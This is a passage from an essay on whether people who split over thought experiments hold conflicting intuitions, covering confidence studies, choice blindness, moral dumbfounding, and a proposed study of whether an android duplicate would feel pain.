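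Other studies have found smaller or less consistent effects. *When fast logic meets slow belief* used logical arguments whose conclusions could be valid but unbelievable, or the reverse. Confidence averaged 2.48 out of 3 when logic and belief conflicted and 2.54 when they agreed. Pennycook (2011), in *Conflict detection in dual-process theory*, varied the group sizes over five experiments and measured response times. People who followed the stereotype took longer on conflict problems only because the group sizes were extreme. Pennycook concluded that people are worse at detecting conflict than De Neys and colleagues had claimed. But confidence may follow a different pattern from response times, since *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* used less extreme group sizes and still found that confidence was clearly lower on conflict problems, at 78% compared with 87%.

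The drop in confidence could occur without anyone having two contrary intuitions. When the numbers and the description agree, a student has two reasons for the answer instead of one, which could raise confidence on those problems without any conflict on the others. Problems with 500 men and 500 women would help distinguish these explanations, because conflict should push confidence below its level when the numbers favour neither answer.

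Even a drop below that level could have another cause. De Neys and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply weigh the two considerations and find the numbers less persuasive. They also describe the signal of conflict as an implicit "gut" feeling that the answer isn't fully warranted. A person can feel that "Jo is a man" is a shaky answer without having the intuition that Jo is a woman.

### Whether a confident person can be torn

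The students who followed the stereotype in the moderate problems were 78% confident on average despite the conflicting numbers, so high confidence doesn't rule out conflict. In the ship studies, too, people who had first answered "both" were usually more sure than not when they had to pick one boat.

Ana could become 95% confident that the singer violated the rule just by deciding that the wording always comes first, and still feel drawn to the other answer. The preprint *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* proposes that conflict makes people stop and think, which might even raise their confidence in the end. In the experiment with Jo, the students who got the first conflict problem right seemed as confident as those who had started with an easy one, but too few got it right to be sure.

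Low confidence is no better a sign of conflict, because Ben and Chloe would have it too. A confidence rating is most useful for comparing two versions of a story that differ only in whether the considerations conflict, especially alongside separate ratings of the two pulls.

### Fifteen thought experiments

The two studies by Knobe and Hannikainen test much more directly whether people are drawn to each answer. According to the abstract that Bauer posted, people's own reports and their mouse movements both gave evidence of conflicting intuitions.

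However, the amount of conflict varied across the fifteen cases. People who rejected an answer tended to feel more drawn to it the more popular it was. So if 80% of people say "A" and 20% say "B", those who say "B" should tend to feel more torn than those who say "A".

This makes sense if most people have both intuitions. When one is stronger in nearly everyone, more people will give the answer it supports, and those who don't will still feel drawn to that answer. If each person had only the intuition that matched their own answer, nobody should feel drawn to another answer just because many people gave it.

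But careless answers could produce the same pattern. Suppose 90 people have only the intuition that A is correct and say so, while 10 others answer everything at random. Five of the 10 will say "A" and five "B", and half of each group will tick "I feel drawn to the other answer". Half of those who said "B" will then appear conflicted, compared with under 3% of those who said "A". Attention checks would reduce this problem, and so would repeating the questions, because careless people would be unlikely to report the same conflict twice.

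Even if the finding reflects real conflict, it suggests limits to how common conflict is. Suppose, for illustration, that the share of people who feel drawn to the answer they rejected equals that answer's popularity. Then half of people would feel conflicted about a case that splits them evenly, but only 18% would about a case that splits them 90 to 10 (9 of the 90 and 9 of the 10). The abstract gives no percentages, and the true relationship may be quite different. But if it has this general shape, conflict is most widespread in cases that divide people about evenly, and someone who gives the popular answer to a lopsided case may feel little pull toward the other answer.

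The finding also complicates Knobe's idea that what gives people their intuitions may be quite separate from what makes them choose an answer. If the two were entirely separate, an answer's popularity would not predict how strongly it attracts those who reject it. An experiment by Hannikainen and colleagues, which Knobe describes, offers a way to explore this. Participants judged cases where a rule's text and purpose diverge, and could win money by giving the same answer as another participant. The incentive made them more likely to follow the text, presumably because they expected others to do so. If it did this without making anyone feel more drawn to the textualist answer, people's choices would be at least partly separate from their intuitions.

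Philosophers would be a useful comparison group because many of them know the arguments on both sides and are unlikely to feel torn just because they lack information. In July, Bauer (2026) announced in *Survey* that Hannikainen and Knobe were recruiting philosophers for a five-minute study of their intuitions about thought experiments. The blog had posted no results by late November.

### Being drawn to an answer or seeing its point

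People who say they feel drawn to the answer they rejected may mean only that it sounds plausible. Some people who chose "both" ships may have meant this. A questionnaire that asks about the rejected answer may even encourage people to read the question this way, because giving the other side some credit seems fair-minded. If popular answers also tend to sound more plausible, that could explain some of Knobe and Hannikainen's self-report results. A wish to seem fair-minded seems less likely to bend the path of a computer mouse, although thinking that an answer is plausible might.

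Research on vision shows that people's answers can change without a clear change in how things look to them. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, participants judged whether a line was longer or shorter than another. The Müller-Lyer illusion shifted their answers, and so did making one answer correct more often than the other. When participants reproduced the line's length, the illusion had a clear effect, but there was slight evidence against any effect of how often each answer was correct. Participants seem to have learned which answer was more likely to be correct, rather than come to see the line differently. A thought experiment has no line to reproduce, so it is harder to tell whether a reader's intuition has changed or only their estimate of which answer is right.

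Readers may also find it hard to tell. McGahhey and Van Leeuwen argue in *Interpreting Intuitions* that many intuitions about thought experiments are like hunches, twinges or "murky feelings" that people then have to interpret, not conscious thoughts with a definite content. If so, a reader who feels a single twinge of unease about calling the singer a rule-breaker might report it as mild doubt, as an intuition that she is innocent, or as being torn. The wording of the question could influence which they choose.

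Researchers could reduce the problem by asking separately how reasonable it is for someone to give each answer and how strongly the case struck the reader that way before they thought it over. The Müller-Lyer lines would make a good practice question. After measuring them, people should say that "equal" is the reasonable answer but that the lines don't look equal. Anyone who says they do look equal may be reporting a belief, and might do the same when asked about the singer.

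## What people's stated reasons show

A reader who rates the pull of both answers at 6 may feel torn or may just find both reasonable, and their own explanation might show which. In the ship studies, one participant wrote that they felt both boats were Drifter, while another wrote that they understood both sides. But people are often wrong about why they gave an answer, and they can argue fluently for the opposite of what they said a few minutes earlier.

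### Signs of conflict and signs of its absence

Suppose someone ticks "yes, she violated the rule" and then explains why. They might give reasons for both answers, admit that they still feel drawn to the other answer, or ask not to give a verdict. All of these suggest conflict, but the admission is the best evidence because it is directly about the contrary intuition. People can list reasons for both answers without feeling drawn to both, as they might in a school essay, and they may decline to give a verdict because they need another fact or have no view.

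Calling the other answer a mistake is only weak evidence that a person feels no conflict. People can reject an answer that still attracts them, as Sloman did with the feminist bank teller.

A person can also understand an answer without being drawn to it. When a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, a teacher can see that the pupil added the tops and the bottoms, but isn't tempted to do the same. Some people may understand the singer's defenders in this way. Others may feel drawn to the answer that she is innocent but have no idea how to defend it.

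### Questions for an interview

An interviewer could ask the following questions about the answer the person rejected:

1. Why might someone give that answer?
2. When you read the story, did it strike you that way yourself, even for a moment?
3. Does it strike you that way now?
4. Suppose you learned for certain that your own answer was correct. Would the other one still seem right?

The first question lets people be fair to the other side, so they have less reason to use the second question to do so. Someone who answers the first well and says no to the rest understands the other answer but isn't drawn to it. A yes to the second and a no to the third suggests that the person has changed their mind. A yes to the fourth suggests that the intuition persists, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion keep looking unequal, although people may be bad at predicting their own reactions.

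The interviewer could then ask the same questions about the neighbour who drums after midnight. Many people could think of an excuse for the drummer, but few are likely to feel that he kept to the rule. Anyone who reports some inclination to say that he did may just be agreeing with the interviewer.

It would be best to interview people straight after the judgement, because they forget their earlier opinions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Goethals and Reckman on busing schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. High school students gave their opinions and, a week or two later, joined a group discussion in which a student working for the researchers argued against them. Most of those who had supported busing turned against it. When the researchers asked what they had originally thought, they recalled, on average, having opposed it.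 Similarly, a person who has settled on "yes" about the singer might later sincerely deny that "no" had ever appealed to them.

### A scheme for coding written explanations

With a large sample, it may be more practical to collect written explanations and sort them. These five codes would be enough for a first attempt:

| Code | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | Reports being drawn to the rejected answer | "It still feels wrong to say she broke it" |
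| Understanding | Gives a reason for the rejected answer without reporting a pull | "Some people would let her off because it was so quiet" |
| No verdict | Declines to choose | "I don't think I can pick one" |
| Two senses | Accepts both answers in different senses | "Technically yes, but not in spirit" |
| Dismissal | Calls the rejected answer a mistake | "Anyone who says no is confusing the rule with the reason for it" |

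An explanation can have more than one code, but only "pull" counts as evidence of conflict by itself. Two people should code each explanation independently, without seeing the writer's ratings, and report how often they agree. They shouldn't code an explanation as "pull" just because it sounds hesitant.

Here are three invented replies from imaginary people who ticked "yes":

- Invented reply 1: "The rule says no music, so yes. But whenever I picture her singing to herself, it seems obvious that she didn't break it."
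- Invented reply 2: "Yes. A lawyer could argue that the rule was about noise and that nobody heard her."
- Invented reply 3: "I ticked yes but would rather not have. Does one little song count as making music?"

The first reply gets the code "pull", because the writer reports how the case keeps striking them. The second gets "understanding". The third gets "no verdict", but the writer may only want to know what the rule covers, so an interviewer would have to ask whether the other answer ever struck them as right.

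### Reasons people make up afterwards

All of this depends on people being able to say what is going on in their minds. Nisbett and Wilson argue that they often can't. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

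In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent, among other things. On average, the word pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause it, not by observing the process that led to it. In their view, people are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. The evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. That second worry applies less to the word pairs, since being reminded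 of Tide by the ocean isn't embarrassing.

In the singer case, a person who says "I said yes because of the wording" is making a claim about what caused their answer, which they may have made up afterwards. If they add "It also seems to me that she didn't", they are reporting how the case seems to them now. The stocking study doesn't cast doubt on that kind of report, because the shoppers were wrong about why one pair seemed better but may well have been right that it did.

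But people's reports of their mental states can also be inaccurate. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat, which stayed steady. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew that the sounds weren't their heartbeat, but when asked, they didn't report less fear. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn also include processes involved in attitudes among those inaccessible to consciousness. If an intuition is a conscious seeming, as Bealer thinks, it can't be hidden from the person who has it, but a mere inclination could be, so someone who doesn't mention an inclination may still have one.

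### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, got people to defend moral views they had just rejected. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

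The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a slip of paper covered some of the statements on its first page. When participants folded that page over the back, the slip stuck to a patch of glue and came off, revealing the same statements with their meaning reversed. For example, "forbidden" had become "permitted". The participants' ratings were unchanged. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which were now the opposite of what the participants had meant.

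Participants failed to correct slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% of them accepted at least one. More than half (53%) argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, as judged unanimously by three raters who read the transcripts without knowing the original answers. The researchers excluded neutral ratings because a reversal doesn't change them. Even when people had chosen 1 or 9, they missed 31% of the reversals.

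These people may have had a contrary intuition all along, which the altered page brought out. This is plausible for issues like surveillance, where many people care about both privacy and safety. But Hall and colleagues point out that if people had moral gut feelings about the statements, the reversed ones should have felt wrong. Someone with two contrary intuitions might have found a reversed statement right in one way, but should also have found it wrong in another, and would probably have hesitated. The participants' unequivocal arguments fit better with having one intuition at a time, or no strong intuition about the issue.

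People may also be good at producing reasons. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises an earlier experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes handed them the other one. They failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other face. People can presumably do the same with moral statements, whether or not they were already drawn to the view they are defending.

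Accepting the swapped option may itself create a pull toward it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people can come to prefer an option they had rejected after it replaces the one they chose. So if participants felt drawn to the reversed view at the end of the interview, that wouldn't show they had felt drawn to it at the start.

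Researchers could test whether latent intuitions play a part by asking people how strongly they feel drawn to each side before reversing any statements. They could then compare people who were equally drawn to the answer they gave. If those who were also drawn to the opposite answer missed more reversals, that would be evidence that a contrary intuition helped them accept the reversed statement. If both groups missed about as many, skill at producing reasons would be the better explanation.

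Whichever explanation is right, the experiment gives reason for caution about the "dismissal" code. Someone who argues confidently that the singer violated the rule might have argued just as confidently that she didn't if a researcher had switched the tick.

### Moral dumbfounding

People can also have an intuition they can't give a reason for. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding. In the best-known story from the original study, *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer asked 31 students at the University of Virginia whether this was OK and argued against those who said it wasn't, reminding them that nobody had come to harm. The share who said it was OK rose only from 20% to 32%. According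 to Haidt, many people eventually say something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong".

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argue that these people did have reasons but stopped giving them. They interviewed 28 students, and 21 disapproved. The interviewer told 19 of the 21 that it was "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but most withdrew reasons they had given earlier, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason. Yet all 21 also said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt under pressure or thought they were supposed to assume there was no harm.

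In another study, of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who disapproved of the act even though they believed that it was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. They found four, and after interviews about their inconsistent answers, only one still qualified as dumbfounded.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, object that these interviews pressure people to be consistent. They also argue that endorsing a reason doesn't show that a judgement rests on it. For example, someone who has decided not to go swimming because it is too much effort may readily agree that the beach will be crowded. In their largest study, 125 of the 502 people said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. More than half of those 125 had endorsed at least one of the principles that were supposed to explain why people condemn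 it.

McHugh and colleagues therefore counted a principle as someone's reason only if that person had also put it into their own words. Of the 294 people who had no reason by this test, 52 (18%) chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". An even stricter test was whether people applied the harm principle to boxing and contact sports as well. That seems too strict, because someone can reasonably think that risking a family relationship is different from risking a sports injury.

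Some people are probably dumbfounded, but far fewer than the 68% who still disapproved at the end of the original study. Comparing the stories also suggests that the pressure of the interview doesn't explain everything. According to lecture notes also titled *Moral Dumbfounding*, participants in the original study less often said they were dumbfounded about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, although the interviewer argued with them about that too. But that story didn't require them to assume that a taboo act was harmless, so Royzman and colleagues' explanation could still account for part of the difference.

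For the singer, this means coders shouldn't require a reason before using the "pull" code. An answer like "I don't know why, but it seems to me she didn't break it" should count. Interviewers should also avoid arguing with people, because Royzman and colleagues found that the interviewer's argument greatly changed what people were willing to say but hardly changed what they believed.

### Using explanations alongside ratings

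Explanations are most useful for finding out what a rating means. If someone gives both answers a 6 and writes "technically yes, but not in spirit", they may have been rating two senses of the question. In their explanations, people may also mention considerations the researchers didn't think to ask about.

A written explanation can't show that a person had two intuitions at the same moment, or what caused either of them. People who write more also have more chances to mention an intuition, so researchers would need to account for length.

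The coding scheme needs testing against evidence that doesn't depend on how people write. Researchers could track people's mouse movements while they judge the singer, and ask for an explanation only afterwards. If people whose explanations are coded "pull" moved the mouse more towards the answer they rejected than people whose explanations are coded "understanding", the two codes probably mark a real difference. If the mouse paths were alike, the codes might only reflect a difference in how people express themselves.

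## A combined test: can an android feel pain?

Researchers can't rule out every rival explanation of a split if they use only one method, whether that is a written explanation, a pair of ratings or a repeated question. A better test would use all three with the same people and the same case. Consciousness is a good subject for such a test because people's answers split sharply and there are some reasons to expect conflict.

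### The android duplicate

In *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will*, Sytsma and Snater (2021) asked participants to imagine that scientists had scanned their body and brain at the molecular level and used the scans to duplicate them. The scientists used the body scan to build an android that looked exactly like the participant. They used the brain scan to make a perfect computer simulation of the participant's working brain, which they put in the android. Participants then rated 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 7 ("agree strongly"), including that it would feel pain when injured.

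Knobe plotted the ratings and found that many people agreed strongly and many disagreed strongly. The 482 participants' average rating was 4.25, near the midpoint, but the test statistics in Sytsma and Snater's supplemental materials imply a standard deviation of about 2.3. The ratings were therefore slightly more polarised than if everyone had picked a number from 1 to 7 at random, which would have given a standard deviation of 2.0. The maximum, with half the participants choosing 1 and half choosing 7, would have been 3.0.

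Careless answers are a concern because the participants had clicked on an advertisement for a free personality test, and only 41% of those who reached a demanding attention check passed it. People who passed gave the android an average of 4.32 for pain, and people who failed gave it 4.15. Random answers would average 4, so the similar averages are only weak evidence that those who failed answered carefully. The statement that the duplicate would understand English is more informative because its averages were well above 4, at 6.05 for people who passed and 5.61 for people who failed. If those who failed were a mixture of random clickers and people who answered like those who passed, only about a fifth of them were clicking at random.

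Most of the participants probably meant their answers. But each rated the statement about pain only once, on a single scale, so the ratings can't show whether anyone had conflicting intuitions.

Another 404 people read about a duplicate that scientists had copied molecule by molecule, so that it had a biological brain. They gave it an average of 4.88 for pain, 0.63 points more than the android got. Ratings of the two duplicates clearly differed on only three of the 25 statements: that the duplicate would feel pain, that it would be alive, and that it would deserve human rights. What a duplicate is made of therefore seems to affect whether people think it would feel pain. But different people read the two stories, so the comparison can't show that anyone who thought the android would feel pain was also drawn to the opposite answer by its computer brain.

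### Reasons to expect conflict

Many philosophers of mind are functionalists, who think having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together, not on what they are made of. The android's simulated brain works just as the original did, which suggests the android would feel pain. But the android is also a computer in an artificial body, and we don't normally think computers can be hurt.

The National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) illustrates both considerations with Harry, an imaginary android whose behaviour is as varied as an adult human's and whose internal organisation is very like ours. Nobody would guess that he isn't an ordinary person, but we may still wonder whether he is a person, since he is "only a computer".

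A reader could weigh these two reasons without having two intuitions. For opposing intuitions, we would want two processes that give different results. Friedman and Jack propose such a pair in *Mapping cognitive structure onto the landscape of philosophical debate*. The brain's default mode network is active when we connect with people's feelings, and its task-positive network is active when we reason about physical mechanisms, among other things. Activity in either network tends to suppress the other. They think this is why we find it so hard to see how a pain could just be an event in the brain.

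Their theory needs some adjustment to apply to the android. We may think of the android as someone who is suffering if we picture it crying out after an injury, and as a mechanism if we picture its circuits. But the functionalist argument for pain is also about a mechanism, so someone following it may be using the second network throughout. The theory therefore gives us more reason to think we would be drawn to "it would feel pain" by imagining the injury than by thinking about the simulated brain.

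### Whether a see-saw allows two intuitions at once

Friedman and Jack compare the two networks to a see-saw and write that they cannot both be fully engaged at once. This seems to predict that readers will waver, seeing a suffering person one moment and a machine the next. It also gives some support to the idea, which Knobe dismissed as ad hoc, that one process stops the other. Friedman and Jack cite evidence that the networks suppress each other even when people are resting in a brain scanner, so this evidence for inhibition does not depend on split answers.

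But the inhibition isn't total. Friedman and Jack say that both networks are active together in some tasks, including creative thinking. An intuition might also outlast the process that produced it. The android might still seem to be in pain for a while after the reader has started thinking about its circuits, just as we can remember the answer to a sum after we stop adding. So we can't infer how strong an intuition is, or how long it lasts, from which network is more active.

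The theory could also explain a split in people's answers without any conflict within a person. Friedman and Jack think that people differ in how readily they use each kind of thinking, and that this affects their philosophical views. They report that more callous people are less likely to believe in dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. Someone who nearly always uses the same kind of thinking might have only one intuition about the android. But they also write that all or most of us can feel the tension between the two kinds, so they don't seem to regard such people as typical.

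Mutual inhibition therefore makes wavering more likely, but a person could still have two moderate intuitions at once, or one that lingers while the other forms.

### Evidence from robots and chatbots

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published study in which the same people rate separately how strongly they are drawn to saying that a machine is conscious and how strongly they are drawn to saying that it is not. Some research on robots comes close. Even the more basic question of why people perceive AI as conscious is "only sparsely studied", according to *AI and Consciousness* (2026).

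*Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 429 and 677 people read about a robot called George. In some versions, his caretaker or creator, Dr Richardson, repeatedly stabs a scalpel into George's sensors. In others, he looks after George. Participants mostly denied that George could feel pain, with group averages between 1.34 and 2.95 out of 7, but they denied it less firmly if Dr Richardson had harmed him.

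The harm also had an opposite effect. People who thought George more capable of pain tended to credit him with more of a mind in general. When the researchers controlled for this, those who read about the harm credited him with less of a mind than those who didn't. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that a reader may feel a conflict between an automatic reaction to the harm and a later attempt to explain it away. That is possible, but each participant read only one version, so the two effects may have occurred in different people. The harm may have made some readers more sympathetic to George and led others to insist that he was just a machine.

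In *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, Maier, Leonhardt and colleagues (2025) measured several brain responses in each of thirty people. The participants learned stories about robots, including one that reports children to the secret police, and then looked at the robots' neutral faces while electrodes recorded the participants' brain activity. The negative stories changed an early response associated with seeing faces and a later one associated with evaluating them, but had no clear effect on a response in between that is associated with fast emotional reactions. Such stories usually do affect that response when the faces are human.

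Maier and colleagues conclude that the brain alternates between treating robots as agents with intentions and as mindless machines, depending on the stage of processing. The evidence that it treats them as agents is stronger than the evidence that it treats them as mindless. The absence of an effect at one stage in 30 people is weak evidence that they saw the robots as mindless at that stage, and weaker evidence that they had an intuition that the robots were mindless. Participants' average rating of how intentional the robots' behaviour was, −7 on a scale from −50 to 50, has the same problem as a single rating of the android's pain. The study was also about intentions, and we might think that a robot intends something without thinking that it can suffer.

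Some people sincerely deny that machines have minds but treat them as if they did. Wieringa and colleagues mention hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that drew sympathy on social media after someone beheaded it in Philadelphia in 2015. They also cite an experiment in which people hesitated more before hitting a small robot with a hammer if they had read about its personal preferences and experiences. *The robotic mentalist* describes research suggesting that our automatic mind-reading may work similarly for robots and humans, and that most of the difference arises when we consciously consider whether a robot has a mind.

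This behaviour might reveal an intuition that contradicts the person's stated belief, as in the Müller-Lyer illusion. But someone can also hesitate with the hammer because they dislike breaking things, or thank a chatbot out of habit. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) distinguishes saying "ChatGPT is conscious" from thinking it, and points out that such statements may express many different attitudes. We should be at least as careful when interpreting a thank-you. Even if the behaviour reveals an intuition, the person's denial may express only a belief rather than a second intuition.

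Julia Stapels and Friederike Eyssel have measured mixed feelings about robots more directly. Their 2021 paper, *Let's not be indifferent about robots*, reports an experiment with 45 people. Participants rated a robot and a neutral stimulus about equally on a scale with opposite ends, but reported very different amounts of ambivalence. Stapels and Eyssel's 2024 paper, *Torn Between Love and Hate*, added mouse-tracking. These results are a good reason not to use a single scale for the android. But they concern whether people evaluate robots positively or negatively, and a robot can be both useful and creepy without contradiction.

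### A design for the android case

A study could go through these steps with each participant:

1. The participant reads Sytsma and Snater's story, with an added sentence explaining that "feel pain" means that the injury would hurt, and not just that the android would pull its hand away. A short question checks that they know a computer runs the android.
2. They rate how strongly the case strikes them as one in which the android would feel pain, and how strongly it strikes them as one in which it would not. Both scales run from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very strongly") and are on the screen together.
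3. They choose "it would feel pain" or "it would not", and say how confident they are.
4. They say whether both answers could be true.
5. They explain their choice in writing.
6. They repeat steps 2 and 3 for an ordinary person and for a shop-window dummy.
7. Four weeks later, they do all of this again.

The added sentence is there because "feel pain" might mean detecting damage and reacting to it. Sytsma and Snater discuss research suggesting that people without philosophical training mostly don't use philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, meaning what an experience is like for the one who has it. So "would it hurt?" is probably a better question than "is it conscious?", which people may take to mean "is it awake?" or "is it aware of things?".

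The person and the dummy show how someone uses the scales when the answer is obvious. A participant who reports a strong feeling that the dummy would feel pain, and also a strong feeling that it would not, probably just tends to choose high numbers. Half of the participants should do step 3 before step 2, since rating both answers might itself make people feel torn.

Researchers could also add harm to the test, as in the experiments on George. If half the participants read that someone deliberately burns the android's hand, their pull towards "it would feel pain" should rise. On the see-saw theory, their pull towards "it would not" should fall at the same time. If it doesn't change, the two pulls are more independent than the theory implies. Wieringa and colleagues couldn't check this, because a single pain rating rises by the same amount whether one pull gets stronger or the other gets weaker.

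### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | The two pull ratings | Confidence in the choice | Can both be true? | Written reasons | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people have different intuitions | One high, one low | Usually high | No | Support one answer | Same choice, similar ratings |
| Individuals have conflicting intuitions | Both high | Often lower than for the person and the dummy | No | Some report a pull towards the rejected answer | Both ratings still high, choice may differ |
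| Careless or random answers | No pattern, even for the person and the dummy | No pattern | No pattern | Short or irrelevant | Unrelated to the first answers |
| Change of mind | One high, one low | Any level | No | Support one answer, perhaps mentioning an earlier view | The high and low ratings may have changed places |
| Two senses of the question | Both high if the person has both senses in mind | High once they settle on a sense | Yes | Distinguish the senses | Same distinction again |

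No single column distinguishes all five. The pull ratings alone can't distinguish conflict from two senses, and someone who has changed their mind may write the same reasons as someone who has only ever had one intuition.

### Why asking again is not enough

Suppose that 55% of people say the android would feel pain and 45% say it would not. If everyone is guessing, with a 55% chance of saying "it would" each time, the chance that a person gives the same answer twice is:

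0.55² + 0.45² = 0.3025 + 0.2025 = 0.505

So 50.5% of people would repeat their answer. Now suppose that everyone is torn and decides afresh each time, again choosing "it would" 55% of the time. The same calculation gives the same result, so nobody could tell the two groups apart by their choices, however many people took part.

The pull ratings can separate them. If someone picks numbers at random, each rating has a 3 in 7 chance of being 5 or more. The chance of two such ratings in one session is (3/7)², or 18.4%, and the chance of two in both sessions is about 3.4%. People who are torn should give two high ratings far more often, and should usually do so again in the second session. The table shows possible results for four samples of 200 people. The figures for guessing are those expected by chance, and the rest are invented.

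| Imaginary sample | Same choice twice | Both pulls 5 or more, first session | Both pulls 5 or more, both sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 101 | 37 | 7 |
| Most are torn and decide afresh each time | 101 | 150 | 135 |
| Most are torn and usually decide the same way | 180 | 150 | 135 |
| Most have one intuition | 190 | 12 | 6 |

The last two samples look much alike if we only know how many people repeated their choice. Their pull ratings are completely different.

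A real study would have to exclude some of the people who gave two high ratings. In the invented data, suppose that 5 of these 135 people also gave two high ratings to the person or the dummy, and another 20 said that both answers could be true. Excluding them leaves 110 people, or 55% of the sample. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 62%, so this wouldn't establish that most people are torn. With a sample of 400 and the same percentages, the interval would run from just over 50% to just under 60%.

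The researchers would have to recruit about 1,400 people to end up with 400 if only 41% passed the attention check, as in Sytsma and Snater's sample, and 70% of those came back after four weeks.

The written reasons would help to check what the ratings mean. If 40 of the 110 people (36%) wrote that they still felt drawn to the answer they rejected, compared with 4 of the other 90 (4%), the high ratings would seem to reflect a pull that people notice in themselves. If the two percentages were about the same, many participants might have given both answers high ratings just because both sounded reasonable.

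The cut-off of 5 is arbitrary, and someone with ratings of 7 and 4 may well be torn. The researchers should therefore choose the cut-off before collecting data and publish all the pairs of ratings, so that others can try a different cut-off.

### Results that would count against conflict

The clearest evidence against conflict within a person would be a low rating for the answer that person rejected. If people who say the android would feel pain are no more drawn to "it would not" for the android than for an ordinary person, they have no noticeable intuition against their own answer. The same is true of people who say the android would not feel pain if they are no more drawn to "it would" for the android than for the dummy. If both results hold four weeks later, the split is a disagreement between people.

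Conflict would also look less common if the two high ratings came mainly from people who say that both answers can be true, since they probably still had two senses of "feel pain" in mind. The same would hold if the ratings came mainly from people who had to rate both answers before choosing one, because the questionnaire may have produced the conflict. If people often gave one high and one low rating in the first session and the reverse in the second, they would be changing their minds.

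Consistent choices would not be evidence against conflicting intuitions, as the third imaginary sample shows, and neither would high confidence. Written reasons that all favor one side would be only weak evidence against conflict.

Someone who rates both answers highly may not feel both intuitions at once. Rating an answer might itself strengthen the pull towards it, so a person who wavers could truthfully give two high ratings. Larsen's two-button method for mixed emotions could help tell the difference, with one button for each answer. People who nearly always let go of one button before pressing the other would probably be wavering.

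## What conflicting intuitions imply for philosophical evidence

Suppose a study of the android supported Knobe by finding that most people were drawn both to "it would feel pain" and to "it would not". Philosophers would still have to decide how much weight to give people's final answers as evidence, which depends partly on how someone who is torn picks an answer.

### How a torn person picks an answer

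A person with conflicting intuitions may choose one answer because it attracts them more, or because they follow a principle such as "the wording comes first". For legal rules, Knobe discusses another possibility, that people pick the answer they expect others to pick. A rule works better if everyone reads it the same way, so people have a reason to coordinate. People who want to coordinate but can't talk to each other tend to choose whatever stands out to all of them, which is called a focal point. Two friends who lose each other in a shopping centre without their phones might both go to the main entrance. The wording of a rule could also be a focal point, because it is the same for everyone, while people may disagree about the rule's purpose.

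*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports studies of this idea with 5,794 participants in total. In one, people in 15 countries judged whether someone had violated a rule, and they mostly based their judgments on its text. Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023) describes one of the rules, which is meant to prevent accidents and punishes any driver whose breath test detects a trace of alcohol. A driver who has used a mouthwash containing alcohol violates only the text, and a driver who has taken ecstasy violates only the purpose.

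The same research included the game that paid people for matching another participant's answer. The players couldn't communicate, and the payment moved their answers towards the text.

People seem to treat the text as a focal point when they are rewarded for matching other people's answers, but it is less clear that they try to match anyone in an ordinary survey. The game also can't show that the participants were torn. If you think 65% of people will say that the driver with the mouthwash broke the law, you can expect to win 65% of the time by saying so too, and 35% of the time by saying he didn't. You therefore have a reason to say he broke the law even if your only intuition is that he didn't.

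### Why groups answer differently

If choosing an answer is a separate step, two groups could have the same pair of intuitions and still give different percentages. Knobe thinks this is the most natural explanation of three known differences:

- People who score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test are more likely to give incompatibilist answers about free will.
- Men are more likely than women to sacrifice one person to save several in dilemmas like the footbridge.
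- People in Poland and Lithuania are more likely than people elsewhere to go by a rule's text.

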